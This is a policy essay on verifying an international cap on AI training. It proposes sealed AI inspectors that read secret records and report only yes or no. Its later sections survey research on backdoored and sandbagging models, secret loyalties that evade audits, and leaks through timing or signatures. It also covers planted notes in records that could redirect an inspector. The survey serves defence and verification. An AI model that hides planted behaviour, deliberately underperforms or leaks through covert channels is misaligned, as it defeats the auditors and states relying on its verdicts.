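A model can become more useful after its training ends. Daley points out that giving a model more computing power to work through a problem can produce new abilities without another training run. A government could also run a million copies of an existing model, or use it to do AI research, without breaking the cap. Preventing this would require separate limits on the use of finished models. Checking those limits is more intrusive because it may involve looking at what people ask the models to do.

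Exempting military data centres would leave an obvious place for an illegal run. As an idea for further research, Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors might check a data centre built inside shipping containers. The military could then move it to a secret location with monitoring equipment still inside. The treaty could also exempt only a small number of chips. With 2,500 H200s, a military would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, but inspectors would have to be sure that it had no other chips.

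### Whether a slowdown could be verified now

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China don't need to wait for new technology. Each could send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies, with access to data centres, staff, computer code, internal messages and records of how the companies use their chips. The companies already record most of this for their own purposes, and AI systems could help inspectors search it. The two governments would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with declared sites, then studying satellite images and electricity use.

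Other researchers give much longer timelines. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research. Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computing as impossible to verify today but possible after five years of serious effort.

Most of this disagreement is about secrecy. Scher and Thiergart accept that physical access can often make up for missing technology, while Harack and colleagues assume that states will want to protect even very sensitive uses of AI. Choussat and Khoja agree that the inspectors they propose would learn companies' secrets, but say rivals can already steal most of those secrets. This is plausible for many research ideas, which spread when the people who know them change companies. It is less plausible for model weights, because even a feasible theft takes time and may fail.

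Choussat and Khoja also compare their plan to nuclear treaties, under which Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors didn't read the other side's messages or study its weapon designs. Their plan requires much deeper access than Washington and Moscow accepted, and the history of refused inspections suggests that both governments would resist it unless they were very frightened.

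If the two governments accepted such access, inspectors could probably verify the cap at declared companies within months. Undeclared chips would be harder to find, because access to laboratories wouldn't reveal a separate cluster run by the military or an intelligence agency. Choussat and Khoja think chip production is concentrated enough to measure confidently. That may become true for new chips, but establishing how many old ones each country has will take time.

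*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. A government that didn't trust any monitoring equipment could demand this simpler check. Inspectors wouldn't learn anything about the owner's models, but the owner would lose all the income and services that the chips provided.

The two governments could start testing the less intrusive methods before they agree on a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement. The two countries could begin by putting power meters and network devices in a data centre that holds no real secrets and letting each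 side's engineers try to cheat.

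## How an AI inspector could read secrets and report only a verdict

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines secret material under agreed conditions and releases only an agreed finding. No two states have yet used one to check a treaty. The idea builds on equipment that nuclear laboratories developed to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without showing a rival how the warhead works.

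### Warhead checks that hide the warhead

The usual solution is an information barrier, meaning equipment or a procedure that measures something secret and releases only a limited result, such as yes or no. Any useful radiation measurement of a classified object is itself classified, as *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* points out. A barrier therefore keeps the measurement inside a closed box and compares it there with an unclassified threshold. The people outside see a green light if the object matches its owner's declaration and a red light if it doesn't.

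*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes two of these devices, which British and Norwegian laboratories built to a joint design and tested at a mock weapons plant in Norway in June 2009. A detector recorded gamma rays from a sealed container, and a program checked whether they came from the declared material. After showing the light, the device deleted all the data it had collected. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of uranium or plutonium, so nobody could learn anything about real weapons.

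The inspected state needs to know that the box won't leak its secrets, and the inspecting state needs to know that the light is genuine. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call these checks certification and authentication, and argue that complicated electronics make both difficult. The British and Norwegian designers used simple modules, and inspectors could ask the host to swap them so that they could check them for alterations. Even after a measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. The talk *Hardware Security at the Limit* describes another project, which used a 6502 processor, a 1970s chip, and stored secrets on punched cards. Its designers reasoned that nobody making a chip that long ago would have hidden a back door in it for use in warhead inspections.

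Glaser and his co-authors proposed not recording the secret at all. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair and uses a different number for each pair.
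2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them to check that she has done this honestly.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number.

Bob sees the totals but can't tell how many marbles came from the bags. If the bags differ and Alice has rigged one pair to hide the difference, she succeeds only if Bob leaves that pair uncounted. Her chance is one in ten, or one in a thousand if they run the procedure three times.

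*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, their 2014 paper in *Nature*, replaces the marbles with neutrons. The inspected state fires them through a warhead at an array of detectors, and each neutron that registers leaves a bubble. Beforehand, the state secretly loads the detectors with bubbles that form the "negative" of a genuine warhead. If the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles and a genuine warhead would add 1,800 at a certain spot, the detector there starts with 3,200. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a flat, uninformative image. If someone has removed plutonium, the image shows a patch where the total is different.

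The inspected state could try to cheat by loading the negative of a fake warhead. To prevent this, it must prepare two arrays, and the inspector chooses at random which one to use on the suspect item and which on a warhead known to be genuine. Cheating has a one in two chance of going undetected in each round, and a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds. Slides by Glaser (2015) give the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 per cent.

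*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the comparison in a laboratory. But a real inspection would need a reference warhead, such as one inspectors had picked from a deployed missile. Neutron images of this kind can't always distinguish weapon material from a carefully chosen substitute, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017).

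### China's AI warhead check

Chinese researchers have proposed using AI to replace the reference warhead. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, simulated a neutron source, a warhead, a plastic wall and an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. The wall has 400 holes, and the inspected state fills 60 per cent of them in a secret random pattern, which scrambles the image and hides the warhead's shape. A neural network reads the bubble counts and outputs either 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

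The two states would train the network together on simulated examples and then seal it. The simulated fakes included a warhead with its uranium enrichment cut from about 96 to 49 per cent, and another missing 4 of its 12 kilograms of enriched uranium.

Malaysia's *The Star* ran the headline *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), but reported that the project had cleared only its first step. The published work is entirely simulation and doesn't report how often the network was wrong. Some of the warhead designs are secret, so outsiders can't repeat all of the tests.

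The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's core. Lyu and his co-authors see this as evidence that the network protects design secrets, since its output depends on the material and not on its arrangement. But under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, a government could present spare uranium and keep the weapon. A treaty therefore has to define what is being counted more carefully when its inspector can detect less.

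### Why use an AI system as the reader

Bubble detectors and gamma-ray detectors can measure physical properties, but compliance with a pacing agreement will often depend on what people wrote. A job that a company logs as "testing" might really be training. Engineers' messages might show that they split a large run into two parts to stay under a cap, or a few lines of code might switch off the record-keeping at night. No instrument measures these things, and inspectors have no reference data centre to compare with a suspect one.

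A human expert who read the records would remember them. During the exercise in Norway, the hosts collected the inspectors' phones and watches, lent them numbered notepads and pens, and read every note before the inspectors left. But the hosts couldn't check what the inspectors remembered. Harack writes in *AI Verification* (2026) that programmers can design code to retain and transmit only what the job requires, and that both sides can inspect that code byte by byte.

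This is true of ordinary software, but less so of an AI model, because nobody can read a trillion weights as a list of instructions. The two states could still inspect the much simpler equipment around the model, which controls what data enters, what leaves and what is kept afterwards. The promise that an AI inspector will not retain the secrets it reads therefore depends mainly on this equipment.

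An AI inspector can also answer broad questions. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with the example of a buyer who wants a forklift. The seller proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little fuel, but the buyer later discovers that it is an elephant. Every proof was correct, but the buyer had not thought to ask about anything else. Similarly, an inspecting state that asks only whether any single run exceeded the cap could miss a model trained in two runs that were each under it. An AI inspector could read all the records and give a one-word answer to a broader question, such as "Do these records show any attempt to evade the cap?"

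In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that an AI system both sides trusted could check complex claims and reveal only the result, but that this would need favourable developments in AI. Models have since become much better at reading code and long records, so the remaining difficulties are more about trust and secure equipment.

### Trusted model environments

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) generalized the idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. They describe a "trusted capable model environment", in which an AI model acts as a neutral third party. Their simplest example is an old cryptography puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the input (two whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). Each enters a number, and the only output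 is one of those two words.

The environment needs three properties:

- The model must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- Information must flow only along routes that the parties have fixed in advance and can verify.
- The model must be able to do the task and must behave as the parties expect.

One of their applications resembles a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' private data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model and a question, the model reads the company's code and database, and it can answer only "YES" or "NO".

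Shumailov and his co-authors acknowledge that each of the three properties was only partly achievable in early 2025. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a network of points was coloured so that no two connected points had the same colour, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. The model was better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly, a finding that is still useful even though current models are far more capable. An AI inspector should likewise write code to add up millions of chip-hours, and save its own judgement for questions that code can't settle.

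Duddu and He (2026) built a working version, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran small language models of 7 to 9 billion weights on an Nvidia H100 chip in its confidential-computing mode. Their system hashes the model's weights, the private documents and the answer. The hardware then uses a secret key to sign the hashes and a new random number supplied by the checker, so that nobody can pass off an old result as new. The signed record shows that a particular model processed particular documents and produced a particular answer.

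Hashing the weights was a one-time step that took about a minute, and the hardware signatures added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. Running a model in confidential mode typically slows it by less than 7 per cent, according to benchmarks that Duddu and He cite. They did not consider attacks on the hardware itself, and everyone involved has to trust Intel and Nvidia, the American companies that made it.

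Harack describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from at least two of them. He thinks current confidential computing is good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it to protect state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

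### An agreement with a machine that forgets

Stephenson and colleagues worked out what such a machine would be worth to two parties who don't trust each other. Their "NDAI" is a non-disclosure agreement that AI agents carry out. An inventor has to show an investor an idea to get paid for it, but the investor can then use the idea without paying.

Suppose an invention is worth $100 million with the investor's help and $40 million without it. If the inventor reveals it, the investor takes it and pays nothing, so the inventor keeps it hidden and earns $40 million. The other $60 million is lost. This resembles the transparency–security trade-off, because both sides would gain from disclosure if the side that saw the secret couldn't exploit it.

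In the model, each side instead sends an AI agent into a secure machine. The inventor's agent reveals everything, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the machine releases the invention and the payment together. If either agent refuses, the machine deletes the whole session. The agents split the gain of $60 million equally, so the inventor gets $70 million and the investor $30 million. In general, if the inventor alone could earn a share α of the full value, the inventor's share of the deal is (1 + α)/2. Both sides do better than without the machine, so both choose to use it.

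A treaty inspection differs from a sale because the inspecting state never receives the records, whereas an investor who buys an invention then owns it. Every inspection ends as a failed sale does, with the deletion of what the machine read, but the machine first releases a verdict.

Agents can make mistakes, so the investor sets a limit on what its agent may spend. Similarly, a short list of permitted answers would limit how much a faulty or manipulated inspector could reveal.

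The secure machine could also fail. Stephenson and his co-authors suggest splitting the secret among five companies that run secure computers, so that any three could reconstruct it but two could not. They assume a 4.4 per cent chance that someone would catch three conspirators, and a loss of $7.5 billion for each company if that happened. Stealing a secret worth V then pays if:

0.956 × V/3 > 0.044 × $7.5 billion

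The break-even value is about $1 billion. The assumptions are admittedly rough, but the method shows why protection that suits a company may not suit a state. The weights of a leading model could be worth more than $1 billion to a rival, and an intelligence agency wouldn't worry about losing cloud customers. A treaty would need guards, sealed rooms and shared control of the equipment as well as commercial penalties.

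A follow-up, *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), studies how agents respond to evidence that their surroundings are secure. An agent can't examine the chip it runs on, so it has to rely on evidence from outside. It would be safer to build a machine that blocks leaks even if someone has tricked the agent into trying to reveal a secret.

### What other methods can and can't do in 2026

Cryptography can provide much stronger guarantees than an AI model, but only for questions that someone can write as an exact calculation. For example, an operator could prove that the chip-hours in its signed records add up to less than a cap, but there is no exact calculation for deciding whether an engineer's message describes an attempt to cheat.

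An AI model can also run on data that stays encrypted throughout. This would remove the need to trust the chip, but it is slow. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a model of only 7 billion weights. At that speed, an inspector that wrote 10,000 tokens of private reasoning before giving its verdict would need about five weeks.

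| Method | What it can check | Main limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Whether a measurement passes a threshold | Needs a special instrument for each question; the electronics could contain a back door |
| Zero-knowledge warhead test | Whether two objects match | Needs a genuine reference object |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether someone did an exact calculation correctly | Can't answer vague questions; slow for large AI models |
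| AI on encrypted data | Open questions about text, without trusting the chip | Minutes per token, even for small models |
| Secure hardware running ordinary code | Any rule that a programmer can write down | Both sides must trust the chip maker; skilled attackers may break in |
| AI inspector on secure hardware | Open questions about text, code and logs | The same hardware risks, and no proof that the answer is right |

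These methods work well together. Ordinary code could total the chip-hours, a cryptographic proof could confirm the total, and the AI inspector could read the documents that the other two methods can't handle. The two states would then have to trust the AI inspector less than if it did all the work.

### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and the inspecting state wants to check six months of records from one large data centre. The inspection could go as follows.

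1. The two states agree on the question and the permitted answers. The question might be "Do these records show a training run above the cap, or an attempt to hide one?", with "yes" and "no" as the only answers. They also decide what happens if the inspector can't tell. Duddu and He's system treats an unreadable answer from its leak monitor as a warning, and a treaty could similarly count "can't tell" as "yes" and require a second look.

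2. They fix the inspector's weights, code and instructions. Each side tests its own copy for as long as it likes, and both record the hash of the final version so that they can detect any later change.

3. They seal the machine. It sits in a guarded room, at the site or in a neutral data centre, with no network connection and with metal shielding to block radio signals. Shumailov and his co-authors even imagine building the model into a special chip and comparing X-ray images of it with the blueprints. The only way out is a simple device that can display one of the two permitted answers.

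4. The operator commits to its records by handing over their hashes. It does this before it learns which records the inspector will examine closely, so it can't tidy them up afterwards. Where monitoring devices hashed the same data during the original work, the two sets of hashes must match.

5. The operator loads the records, and the inspector reads them. It can write programs, compare logs with electricity readings and go back to earlier documents. All of its notes stay inside the machine.

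6. The machine releases the verdict to both states at the same time, along with a signed record that ties the answer to the agreed model, question and documents.

7. Both sides watch as technicians cut the power, erase the memory and destroy any part that might still hold data.

A hash doesn't reveal a long document, but a rival can work out the contents of a short one by guessing. If a record contained only the number of chips at a site, the rival could hash every number up to a million in about a second and see which one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it.

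The host may also be able to observe which files the inspector opens, and in what order, and guess from this what the other side suspects. Duddu and He's system avoids this by reading every record in the same order, whatever the question. In their test, an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record fell from 63 to 5 per cent. The method becomes impractical above about 100,000 records, and a large data centre would produce far more, so inspectors would need to work on samples or summaries.

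### Four ways of not retaining anything

A government that says an AI inspector "keeps nothing" could mean any of four things, and a secure inspection needs all four.

First, the inspector doesn't learn from what it reads. A person would remember a clever training method, but running an AI model normally leaves its weights unchanged. The two states can confirm this by comparing hashes of the weights from before and after the inspection, or they can store the weights on a device that can't be rewritten. The inspection doesn't change other copies of the model in Washington or Beijing either.

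Even if the model's weights don't change, the machine it runs on can retain secrets. While the model works, the machine holds the documents, the model's notes and many intermediate results, and ordinary software often saves copies in logs or temporary files. Shumailov and his co-authors warned in 2025 that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips didn't guarantee that their memory would be confidential or clear itself. They suggested isolating the machine and switching it off between uses. Designers should also leave out hard drives wherever they can.

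Erasing the memory does no good if the secret has already left the machine. A machine can send information through cables and radio, but also through its power use, its heat or the time it takes to answer. Duddu and He found that longer answers take longer to produce, so the response time could reveal something about the private data. To prevent this, they made the model generate the same number of tokens every time by padding shorter answers.

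The last meaning is that no hardware with traces of the data survives. The inspected state could keep the machine without exposing its own secrets, but the machine may also hold secrets of the inspecting state, such as a test for knowledge of biological weapons. Harack points out that a developer who sees the questions can train a model to pass the test. In that case, neither side can safely let the other keep the machine, so they would have to destroy the memory chips together or leave them under joint guard.

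Complete erasure also destroys the inspector's reasons. If the verdict is "yes" and the inspected state denies it, nobody can look at the notes to find out what the inspector saw. But the operator's committed records would still exist, so a second inspector could read them.

### How much could leak through the verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two possibilities. A thousand verdicts therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is roughly one sentence of English text. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 verdicts a year, copying the weights through the verdicts would take 8 billion years.

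The limit holds even if a spy has reprogrammed the inspector to encode secrets in its answers. An honest inspector would reveal much less, because most of its answers would be predictable. If it finds compliance 99 per cent of the time, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, and a thousand verdicts carry about 10 bytes.

But the calculation includes only the words "yes" and "no". If a sabotaged machine could choose the second within an hour at which to answer, the timing would carry almost 12 more bits per verdict, and a thousand verdicts could leak about 1,600 bytes instead of 125. The machine should therefore answer at a fixed time. A tampered machine could also hide a message in the signed record, since some kinds of digital signature contain random numbers. The two states could choose a kind that allows only one valid signature for each verdict.

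The weights are the easiest secret to protect in this way because they are so large, but many other valuable secrets are tiny. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits long. If a rival had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, a sabotaged inspector could reveal the key in 256 verdicts, and the rival could then decrypt the whole terabyte.

Even a one-bit answer can give rivals valuable information. Stephenson and his co-authors give the example of the Manhattan Project. If its scientists had announced only that they had achieved a controlled chain reaction, rival bomb programmes could have stopped wasting time on methods that didn't work. An inspector that answered "Has this laboratory automated most of its AI research?" might help rivals in the same way. The answer could also hurt a state in negotiations by revealing that it is weak. In the earlier bargaining example, a weak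 lagging state got 0.4 of the prize if its rival thought it was strong, but only 0.1 if the rival knew the truth.

The danger grows if the inspecting state can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres. If the state could ask the inspector "Is the secret data centre in the northern half?" and then keep halving the remaining area, 24 answers would locate the site to within a square kilometre. If China had up to a million chips, ten answers would narrow the number to a range of about 1,000. Each question might look harmless, so the inspected state would have to judge the whole series.

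Free-text reports are even riskier. A 500-word report contains about 3,000 bytes, so a thousand of them could carry 3 megabytes. That is a tiny fraction of a terabyte of weights, but it is enough for tens of thousands of lines of code, which could include a company's best training methods.

Duddu and He tested how easily someone could trick a model into repeating private details in its written answers. In one set of tests, hostile questions extracted such details from unprotected models in 57 to 100 per cent of answers. The researchers then trained the models to resist, and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. After these changes, leaks appeared in no more than about 5 per cent of answers on average across all their tests. At 5 per cent, 50 of every thousand reports would still leak. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers counted only the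 private details that an automatic detector had identified in advance. A separate device that accepts only "yes" or "no" would have blocked all of these written leaks.

A treaty can reduce the remaining risk by fixing the questions and limiting how often each side may ask them. It can also combine verdicts. If the inspector checks 100 data centres and reports only whether all of them complied, a year without violations reveals one bit instead of up to 100. If one site has broken the rules, the other side can find it with at most seven more yes-or-no questions, each about half of the remaining sites.

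## Whether both sides could trust the same AI inspector

The inspected state fears that an AI inspector will leak its secrets, while the inspecting state fears that someone has built, altered or misled the inspector so that it clears a violator. These fears need different remedies. A fairly simple device, such as a sealed machine that can display only "yes" or "no", can limit what even a compromised inspector reveals. But it can't make the answer correct, which depends on the model.

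### Whether a model can keep a secret

Developers can train a model to keep secrets, but not yet reliably enough for state secrets. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when questioned. The models confessed much less often, but an AI investigator that could only chat with them still identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Some models still showed the behaviour in ordinary answers.

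An inspector might similarly refuse to discuss a document but reveal its contents when answering other questions. The comparison is loose, because these secrets were habits the models learned in training, not documents they had read. Duddu and He's models did read private documents, which is closer to what an inspector would do, and they still sometimes leaked information after training and filtering. The inspected state would do better to rely on the yes-or-no device than on the model to keep its secrets.

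Even with that device, the inspected state is still at risk, because a rival could rig the inspector to output "yes" for an innocent site and use that as an excuse to demand a more intrusive visit. Both states therefore need to know whether the model's answers are honest.

### Why the weights don't show how a model will behave

If both states have the inspector's weights, they can confirm that the model in the sealed machine is the one they approved, but this doesn't show that it is honest. Training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, each of which affects many unrelated answers, so nobody can identify the ones that make it report a violation.

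Anyone with the weights can run the model to see how it responds to a particular input, but nobody can run it on every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs of only 100 tokens. A model could pass a million tests and still behave differently on a phrase that nobody tried. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this problem with the radiation readings that inspectors relied on under the Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

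Researchers are developing tools that can provide clues by interpreting a model's internal activity. In the AuditBench tests, these tools helped with some models, but the investigator had its highest success rate, 58.0 per cent, with a tool that used a second model to write many varied prompts. On the hardest group of models to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the tests don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

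### What theory says about planted behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular signal in the input switches on. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that shows how to get any application approved by changing a few details.

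An inspected state would be well placed to use a backdoor in the AI inspector, because the state writes the records the inspector reads. A small change to a log file could trigger the backdoor.

The paper has two main results. One applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories, but it assumes that the examiner can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. The other holds even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. In that second result, the dishonest trainer departs from the agreed procedure only by tampering with the random numbers it uses. Both results assume that some mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time, as does much of modern cryptography.

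Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the second result to a class of deeper networks. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the tampered model from an untampered one. The backdoor's owner can find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, so an inspector with this backdoor might read a violator's records much as it would read innocent ones. But the proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, which today's large language models don't have. The paper also points out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key could find input changes that worked even better than the owner's.

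Other results are more favourable to the defender. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples, for instance by marking some violators' records as compliant. If the model can learn the attacker's secret rule from those labels, a defender can learn it too, given full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For an easy rule, the most accurate backdoor was right 94 per cent of the time and the defender's reconstruction was right 93 per cent of the time. For a very hard rule, neither did better than guessing.

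But the defender needs examples that contain the signal, and an inspecting state wouldn't know which records those were. A state that runs the training could also tamper with the model in other ways. The result is therefore most reassuring when a rival can contribute data but control nothing else.

The two states might also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose someone has rigged a calculator to give the wrong answer to 350 + 420. You could pick a random number, such as 137, and have the calculator work out 350 + 137 = 487 and 420 − 137 = 283, then add those results to get 770. The calculator never receives the sum that would trigger the false answer. If you repeat this with other random numbers and take the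 most common answer, occasional errors on other sums won't matter much.

The proofs cover only tasks with a simple mathematical structure, and reading engineers' messages isn't one of them. Treaty technicians could still try something similar, such as rewording and reordering the records before the inspector reads them. This might destroy a signal nobody had noticed, but it might also destroy real evidence. They could also train the model a little more, though the 2022 paper describes backdoors that survive further training.

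### How often auditors find planted faults in a model

These proofs describe the most a careful attacker could achieve. In experiments, auditors have often missed much cruder tampering.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, that resembles the inspecting state's problem. One team prepared five models, two that deliberately did badly on tests and three harmless ones, and a team of auditors had to work out which were which. The first team also gave some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and had accused all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

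Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable error rate, and two governments could spend months on the same job. But the contest included an opponent trying to fool the auditors, as a treaty would. In the contest, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question also made it perform at its full ability on that test. Some harmless models improved too, so the training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The two states could train their inspector on correctly judged records before each use, whether or not they suspected it.

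A secret loyalty to one government would be harder to find than general bad behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models otherwise behaved normally. Auditors tried five questioning techniques and never detected the loyalty without knowing which politician it served. Even when they knew, their best technique succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

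Treaty auditors would start with that advantage, because an inspector with a secret loyalty would almost certainly be loyal to one of the two states. They could also have access to the inspector's weights, which these auditors didn't use.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they looked. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven with the worst rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the worst rating was. These counts are tiny, and a skilled attacker might write less obvious examples, but a single bad conversation would be enough to start an investigation. A state should therefore insist on seeing the inspector's training data as well as the finished model.

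The same applies to later changes. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that could examine the new training data and the model before and after the change. It caught half of the malicious changes with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising test. An auditor trains a small part of the model on examples of the suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it tends to learn it faster than one that doesn't. The test distinguished five specially prepared models from their clean counterparts after ten kinds of hostile prompt had failed.

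The auditor doesn't need to know the secret signal but does have to guess the behaviour it triggers. That is easier than usual in a treaty, because the obvious suspicion is that the inspector clears one side's violations. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their test with other methods in a realistic audit, and they used models much smaller than the best ones.

### How well AI systems read records that someone has doctored

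Even an honest inspector might not notice what a violator has hidden. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to this detection task in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. An expert carried out ten research projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Auditors received the reports, code, results and logs of file changes and commands, and had to say whether someone had sabotaged the work and how.

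The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes for each project, help from AI and permission to run experiments. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best AI auditors reached 73 to 74 per cent without running experiments. On average, people fully identified 17 per cent of the planted faults, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. Thirteen of the 33 faults were not fully identified by any human or AI, and five of those were serious enough to distort the main conclusion.

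Auditors who found one fault still missed others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a major fault and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed the other two.

A treaty inspector might do better at checking compute, because an illegal training run uses chip-hours and electricity that someone has to explain. By contrast, many of the faults in this experiment were poor scientific choices, which honest researchers also make. Deciding whether engineers meant to evade a cap is more like the task in the experiment and would probably be just as hard.

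A violator would also choose its method carefully. Before seeing any audits, the expert rated how easy each sabotage would be to catch. No human or AI auditor even partly identified a fault in the projects with sabotage rated hardest to catch. An average detection rate therefore overstates the chance of catching a state that can try many disguises and use only the best.

The records could mislead the inspector. A violator might leave a note that looks like an instruction to skip a certain folder, and language models sometimes follow instructions in material they are only supposed to examine. False leads could also do harm. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries from another auditing tool, its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent, partly because it followed the summaries' suggestions and explored less on its own. With another tool, meant to make the models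 more honest, the rate fell to 22.3 per cent, and the models often reported faults they didn't have. Nobody had designed either tool to deceive the investigator, so a deliberate false trail might do more damage.

The best protection is evidence the operator didn't write, such as electricity readings and hashes from the network, which can expose a false story no matter how convincing the operator's documents are.

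### Who would build and run the inspector

The two states could train one inspector together. Each would see all the data and code. They could also generate the random numbers jointly, to prevent the kind of tampering in the 2022 proof. Each state would choose a secret number and give the other its hash, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. In 2022, Goldwasser and her co-authors also suggested making the trainer prove that it had followed the agreed procedure, but such proofs take much more computing than the training itself.

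Building the inspector jointly gives each side a chance to cheat. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a rival could insert a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. The leading state would also object that helping to build a very capable inspector could teach the lagging state how to build better models, so it would probably offer a model well short of its best.

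Both states could more easily trust an open model, whose weights anyone can download. They could study it for as long as they liked, and if its developer released it before anyone proposed it as an inspector, the developer would have had less reason to rig it for that job. The designers who used a 1970s chip for warhead inspections reasoned the same way. But a violator could practise against its own copy until it found false records that the model accepted. To make this harder, the states could approve several open models and draw one at random after the operator has committed to its records, so that a violator would have to fool all of them to be sure of passing.

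If each side supplies its own AI inspector, neither state has to rely on a model that its rival built. But a state that fully controls its inspector can dictate its reports. If one inspector is enough to establish a violation, the inspecting state can accuse its rival whenever it likes, and if both inspectors must agree, the inspected state can block every finding. The two sides could discourage this by mixing made-up records with known answers into the real ones. An inspector that always cleared its own side would soon fail these tests, although one that gave false clearances only when the records contained a secret signal could pass every test.

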